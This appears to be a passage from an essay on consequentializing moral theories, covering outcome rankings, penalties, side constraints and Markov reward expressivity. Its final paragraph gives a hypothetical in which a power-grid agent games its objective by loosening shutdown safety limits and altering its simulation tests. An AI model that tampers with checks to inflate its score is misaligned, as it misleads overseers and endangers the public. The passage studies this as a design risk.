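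Alternatively, we can accept that "ought" has two senses. According to *Ought, Agents, and Actions* (2010), moral philosophers often use the word for a relation between an agent and an action, but accept that it also has an evaluative sense, roughly that something would be the case if things were ideal. We can then say that it ought to be that the gambler bets and wins, even though he has no obligation to bet.

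### What a whole-course objective can endorse

Whether a whole-course objective can endorse a state that ought not to obtain depends on what "ought" means. The table is for cases where the person knows what each option will lead to, and the objective adds up all the good and bad in each course without giving extra weight to rights or promises.

| What "it ought not to obtain" means | Can the objective endorse such a state? | Example |
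|---|---|---|
| The state is bad in itself | Yes, if the state is useful or unavoidable | The pain that reveals a patient's appendicitis |
| Something counts against the state, though other things may outweigh it | Yes, in almost any difficult choice | Breaking a trivial promise to prevent an accident |
| Someone ought to prevent the state | Yes, unless people always ought to produce the most good | The sheriff's hanging an innocent man to save five |
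| The state obtains in none of the best possible worlds | Yes, if every available course is bad | The flooded farm |
| The state obtains in none of the best worlds still open, ranked by total value | No | The farm again, which now ought to flood because the only other option is worse |
| The state obtains in none of the best worlds still open, ranked first by how few rights people violate in them | Yes, if violating more rights would produce more good | Killing one person to save five from a disease |
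| Some fact requires that the state not obtain, and nothing overrides the requirement | Yes, if the requirement does not depend on the total | Anna's giving Ben's money to Carla because it will do slightly more good |

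## Writing an objective that separates goodness from ought

An objective that adds up all the good and bad in a course of events can still require the sheriff to hang an innocent man, and Anna to give Ben's money to Carla. Someone who rejects these verdicts could describe outcomes more fully, so that the score also reflects how things came about. She could also subtract a penalty for certain kinds of acts, or leave the scores alone and add a side constraint that forbids the acts outright. If fuller descriptions or penalties are enough, an objective needs only a ranking of outcomes, whereas a side constraint adds something that is not a value.

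### Describing outcomes more fully

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of describing the result of a choice. A *culmination outcome* is only the end result. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process, such as who made the choice, what they chose from and what they did to get it. In a 1997 example, Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't hurry over to take it himself. He would end up in the same chair either way, so the culmination outcomes are the same. The comprehensive outcomes differ because in one of them he rushed to take the best seat.

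The guest seems inconsistent if we look only at culmination outcomes, since he wants the chair but declines to take it. His preferences make sense once we include the process. Similarly, Nina's forgery, which matters on Nozick's historical principles, appears only in her comprehensive outcome.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if someone performed an act, including the act itself, as part of the act's outcome. Describing the outcome this fully does not affect its score unless the process also has a value of its own. A. C. Ewing gave promise-breaking such a value in 1948 by holding that it is intrinsically bad.

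But counting broken promises as bad does not protect Anna's promise if breaking it would stop two strangers from breaking theirs. In the early 1980s, Sen answered this problem by letting rankings differ from person to person. A bystander has no good reason to prefer two broken promises to one. But Anna has a special responsibility for her own promise, so she may rank a course of events in which she keeps it and the strangers break theirs above one in which only she breaks hers. If she chooses the course that ranks highest *for her*, she repays Ben.

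### From verdicts to rankings

Once a ranking can reflect any feature of an act and can differ from person to person, it seems able to reproduce almost any moral view. To *consequentialize* a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the highest-ranked outcome always agrees with the theory's verdicts. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for doing this, which is to take whatever the theory considers relevant to whether an act is right and build it into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, a broken promise outweighs any amount of anything else.

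Douglas Portmore describes a more mechanical procedure:

1. List the acts available in some choice.
2. Find out which of them the theory permits.
3. Rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one.
4. If the theory treats some acts as morally better than others, rank their outcomes in the same order.
5. Do the same for every other possible choice.

Suppose the theory forbids the sheriff to hang one man to stop a mob from hanging five. The procedure then ranks the outcome with five hangings above the one with a single hanging. Under the resulting objective, the sheriff should refuse, and he can still say that he chose the highest-ranked outcome.

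Philosophers consequentialize for different reasons. Portmore wants to keep the utilitarian idea he finds compelling, that people may always bring about the outcome they ought to prefer, while avoiding utilitarianism's worst verdicts. Dreier wants to show that the line between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant. On his view, two theories with the same verdicts differ only in how they are expressed, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit do. Seth Lazar has the practical aim of using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Decision theory requires values for outcomes, and consequentializing supplies them.

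### Verdicts that resist

Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialized, even on a definition of consequentialism chosen to make the task easy. On this definition, "the good" means whatever we ought to maximise. "We ought to maximise the good" can still be false, because there may not be exactly one thing we ought to maximise. Brown compares it to a claim about phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought all burning bodies release. "Burning bodies release the substance that burning bodies release" looks like a tautology, but it is false because there is no such substance.

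Brown proves that a theory directs everyone to maximise a single complete ranking of possible worlds if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** if two people had to choose between the same worlds, the same choices would be right for both.
- **No dilemmas:** every choice includes at least one right option.
- **Dominance:** if one option is right and another is wrong in some choice, the wrong one is never right when the other is available.

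A theory with side constraints is not agent-neutral. Suppose that in one world only Anna violates someone's rights, and in another only Ben does. On such a theory, if Anna had to choose between these worlds, she ought to choose the one in which Ben is the violator, but Ben ought to choose the other. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights allows dilemmas if people sometimes cannot avoid violating some right.

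The dominance condition rules out *satisficing* theories, on which an option is right if it is good enough. In Brown's example, an option is right if it contains at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose two options contain 100 and 80 units. If a third option contains 120, the threshold is 96, so the 100 is right and the 80 is wrong. If the third contains only 60, the threshold falls to 80, so both are right. No fixed ranking produces both results, since the 80 would have to rank below the 100 in one choice but not in the other.

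These obstacles matter less to someone writing an objective than to someone looking for a theory of the good. Sen's rankings for each person reproduce side constraints, but Brown objects that they give each person a different thing to maximise. One possible reply is that everyone could aim at "the good relative to the agent", just as two runners can both aim at winning the race. But Brown shows that people's duties don't determine how an outcome for Anna compares with an outcome for Ben, so many different rankings fit those duties equally well. This is a good reason to deny that such a ranking measures *the* good. But the sheriff only needs to rank the options in front of him, not compare his outcomes with anyone else's.

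Satisficing is also possible if a comprehensive outcome includes what the person could have chosen instead. Settling for 80 when 120 was available is then a different outcome from settling for 80 when the best alternative was 100, so we can rank the two differently. But we can no longer evaluate each option by itself and then compare them.

Dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are harder to capture in a ranking. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Each option ranks below another, so each is wrong, as the theory requires. But a person who tries to follow this ranking has no option to take. Dreier considers theories that allow dilemmas implausible and prefers to reject them.

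Another common verdict is that people may sometimes do less than the best. Suppose you have a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and you have the only aspirin. Taking it yourself would relieve more pain, but most people think you may also give it to the stranger. Theodore Sider proposed ranking outcomes in two ways, by how good they are overall and by how good they are for everyone except the agent. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on both rankings. Taking the aspirin ranks higher overall and giving it away ranks higher for everyone else, so you may do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a form of consequentialism, while Brown does not, because it violates dominance. Sider's theory gives each outcome two scores, so it needs a rule for cases where the scores rank the acts differently.

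### What "best" comes to mean

Consequentializing is easy, which is also the main objection to it. If we build the ranking from verdicts about what people ought to do, then "the sheriff ought to bring about the best outcome" means little more than that he ought to do what he ought to do. He could not use the ranking to find out whether he may hang the man, because we had to answer that question before we could build the ranking.

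The method also works with moral theories other than consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by holding that an act is right if it respects humanity, and that it respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure. Restating utilitarianism this way would not show that utilitarians are Kantians.

Brown replies that consequentialism has some content, because it excludes dilemmas, satisficing and duties that differ from person to person. That answers the charge that it is completely empty, but a theory can meet all of Brown's conditions and still require almost anything, including the hanging.

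Portmore has a stronger answer. He starts from judgements about which outcomes a person ought to prefer, instead of deriving the ranking of outcomes from verdicts about what the person ought to do. He then compares the two kinds of judgement and revises both until they fit. They do seem to be independent. Suppose a lifeguard can rescue only one of two groups, and a father's daughter is in the smaller one. The father can think that the lifeguard ought to save the larger group and also that he himself ought to hope the lifeguard saves the smaller one.

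But independent judgements can also conflict. A mother may think that she ought to turn her daughter in to the police and that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. Portmore ranks outcomes by what the agent ought to prefer and judges acts by that ranking, so he has to reject one of these judgements. Others can accept both and conclude that what we ought to do does not always follow from what we ought to prefer.

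Critics also say that the method explains things in the wrong order. Ross and E. F. Carritt thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking them is wrong. Christopher Howard makes a similar complaint about a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If killing the sixth is wrong because you ought to prefer not to kill anyone yourself, the explanation is about you, when it should be about the person you would kill. Portmore's side can answer that you ought to have this preference because you owe the victim respect. This answer is consistent, but it makes the victim's claim to respect more basic than the ranking.

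The method also makes it harder to keep goodness and ought apart. If the sheriff ought to refuse, a ranking that puts five hangings above one gives the right verdict. But it no longer shows that five deaths are worse than one, which the sheriff himself would admit. To know both how good an outcome is and whether someone may bring it about, we need a separate score for goodness.

Two people who rank outcomes the same way can still disagree about what someone ought to do. In an example from Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if a man raises both arms, acceptable things if he raises neither, and dreadful things if he raises only the left. He can raise both, but if he raises his left arm, he won't in fact raise his right. Some philosophers conclude that he ought not to raise his left arm, because the result would be dreadful, while others conclude that he ought to, because raising it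 is part of the best thing he can do. Improving the ranking won't settle this dispute, because the two sides need a principle about how "ought" depends on the ranking.

### Subtracting a penalty

A penalty is easier to write than a complete ranking. Suppose Iris raises money for a children's clinic. She can forge a letter from a dying donor, which will do 100 units of good for the clinic, or send an honest appeal, which will do 40. Her objective subtracts a fixed amount for forgery.

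| Penalty | Forged letter | Honest appeal | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | Forged letter |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | Forged letter |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| 61 | 39 | 40 | Honest appeal |

A penalty of 50 is larger than the value of the honest appeal, but Iris still forges the letter. To stop her, the penalty must exceed the 60-unit difference in value between the forgery and the best honest alternative. If the forged letter did 500 units of good, the penalty would have to exceed 460.

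If there is a limit to how much good a forgery can do, a large enough penalty will always prevent forgery. For example, if no forgery is worth more than 1,000 and there is always an honest alternative worth at least 0, a penalty of 1,001 is enough. If there is no limit, no fixed penalty *P* is enough, because Iris will forge the letter when the forgery is worth more than 40 + *P*. Enough good can then outweigh any finite penalty, which fits Ross's view of promises but not an absolute prohibition.

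A penalty for every violation, whoever commits it, fails here as it did for Anna's promise, and a larger penalty does not help. If the sheriff's objective subtracts 1,000 each time anyone hangs an innocent person, it subtracts 1,000 if he hangs one man and 5,000 if he lets the mob hang five. Raising the penalty to a million per hanging widens the gap in favour of hanging the one man. Nozick called this kind of objective a "utilitarianism of rights", because it minimises violations of rights instead of maximising happiness.

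We could instead penalise the sheriff 1,000 points only for each hanging he carries out himself, and count every death as −100. Hanging one man then scores −1,100, while letting the mob hang five scores −500, so he refuses. But if the mob were going to hang twelve people, refusing would score −1,200, so he would hang the man.

Counting only a person's own violations also raises a problem about time. Suppose a politician will tell five lies tomorrow unless she tells one today. A penalty for each of her own lies favours lying today, but many people who believe in a constraint against lying think it forbids today's lie. S. Andrew Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) that consequentializers let value vary with the time as well as the agent. The politician could then count only today's lie when she decides today. This gives the verdict those people want, but the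 penalty no longer measures how bad lies are, since one lie today is surely not worse than five similar lies tomorrow.

Schroeder also describes how to recast an absolute ban on lying by having each person assign infinite disvalue to her own lies, so that no gain could justify one. But multiplying an infinite loss by any nonzero probability still gives an infinite loss. If every option carries some slight risk that she will lie, every option scores infinitely badly, and the objective gives no way to rank them.

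Dreier's recipe avoids infinite numbers by comparing options on lying first and using everything else only to break ties. But if we compare the *risk* of lying first, a one-in-a-billion difference in that risk will matter more than whether the clinic survives.

### Forbidding the act

With a side constraint, Iris removes every option that involves forgery before she compares scores, then chooses the best of what is left. She sends the honest appeal whether the forged letter would do 100 units of good or a million. The constraint does not change the value of either option, so she can admit that the letter would do more good for the clinic and still say that she may not write it. Of the three designs, this one keeps goodness and ought apart most clearly.

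The constraint has to concern what the agent does. "Do not hang an innocent person" leaves the sheriff free to refuse to hang the man. "Let no innocent person hang" rules out both of his options, since someone innocent will hang either way. If he follows it as closely as he can, he will hang one man to save five.

Side constraints also cannot settle every question about what ought to obtain. When Lucy could be overjoyed, her being only moderately pleased ought not to obtain, even though someone could bring it about without violating anyone's rights. We have to compare the value of her alternatives to reach that verdict. An objective with side constraints must therefore still rank the options the constraints permit.

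One drawback of this design is that constraints can conflict when some of them require action. If they only forbade actions, and doing nothing were always possible, people could satisfy them all by doing nothing. But suppose a doctor has promised a patient not to reveal his infection and has promised the patient's wife to warn her of any danger to her health. If both promises are absolute, every option is forbidden. The doctor could rank the promises by importance or commit the less serious violation, but either way he would be weighing one wrong against another, which the constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

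Risk is a second difficulty. A constraint against killing innocent people clearly forbids shooting one, but every car journey also carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian. Nobody may drive if the constraint forbids every act that might kill someone, but if it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, people may play Russian roulette with strangers. We might forbid acts with more than a 0.1% chance of killing someone. But then two acts that each carry a 0.06% chance are both permitted, although doing both carries a chance of about 0.12%. It is unclear whether planning to do both is forbidden.

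Lazar consequentializes to deal with this kind of uncertainty. If killing a pedestrian has a disvalue of 1,000, a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so has an expected disvalue of only 0.01, so an ordinary journey is worth the risk. But this makes the constraint a finite penalty again, so a gain of more than 1,000 would justify killing a pedestrian for certain.

The most troubling problem is that a constraint may forbid someone from preventing a disaster. Suppose the mob will burn down the town and kill 10,000 people unless the sheriff hangs the innocent man. If the constraint has no exceptions, he must refuse. Geach would accept this, but many people who think the sheriff may not hang one man to save five hesitate when the number is 10,000. Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when violating one is the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

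A common compromise is that a constraint holds until enough is at stake. Suppose Iris may not forge a letter unless it would do over 1,000 units more good than any honest alternative. She will make the same choices as someone who subtracts 1,000 units from an outcome's value for each forgery she herself commits. The two can still explain their choices differently, since only the second thinks a forgery makes the outcome worse. But a defender of constraints who accepts the compromise can no longer object that penalties allow wrongdoing when it does enough good.

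### What a reward can express

Computer scientists have studied a similar question in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, and it is *Markov* if that number depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each situation. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function makes the acceptable policies score higher than all the others.

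One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do. Another has the same structure as a case in which a robot cleans a kitchen and then a bathroom, using a red or a blue cloth in each. For hygiene, it must use a different colour in each room. The reward depends only on the room and the colour.

1. The acceptable policies are red then blue, and blue then red.
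2. Together, they collect the rewards for red in the kitchen, blue in the bathroom, blue in the kitchen and red in the bathroom.
3. The unacceptable policies, red in both rooms and blue in both rooms, together collect the same four rewards.
4. So the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both of the unacceptable ones.

The robot can avoid the problem by keeping a record of which cloth it used in the kitchen. If the state includes this record, the reward can depend on whether the robot changes cloths. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that adding such information to the state can resolve this kind of counterexample. This is similar to Sen's move from culmination to comprehensive outcomes.

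The remedy does not work for policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Such policies lead to the same events, so they get the same score under any objective that scores only what happens.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. They then trained agents on a grid containing a goal and a fire, where moves sometimes went astray. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Agents with a reward designed to match those policies learned one of them. Agents that gained a point for reaching the goal and lost a point for entering the fire came close to matching them, but not perfectly.

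Later work has looked for richer kinds of reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that using several rewards can characterise every set of policies apart from degenerate cases, which recalls Sider's use of two rankings. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a 2025 proposal by Ávila Pires and colleagues that allows goals such as keeping a running total within a range. Abel and Ho also stress that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when people's combined preferences form a cycle, no single reward can represent them, just as no ordinary ranking could reproduce a dilemma.

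An objective that could express what its designer wants may still be too hard to write. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score only outcomes, which can be whole histories of observations. They prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to make such an objective safe for a highly capable agent. Their main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This is rarely true, but they argue that relaxing the assumption helps less than one might expect.

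In their illustration, an agent that manages software for a power grid scores well if there are few outages and the code passes its simulation tests. To raise its score, it loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and alters the simulator, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer can penalise or forbid either trick after discovering it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Scoring actions directly, for example by how closely they match what people do, avoids this problem, but an agent that only imitates people will not discover a cure for cancer if nobody knows how to find one.
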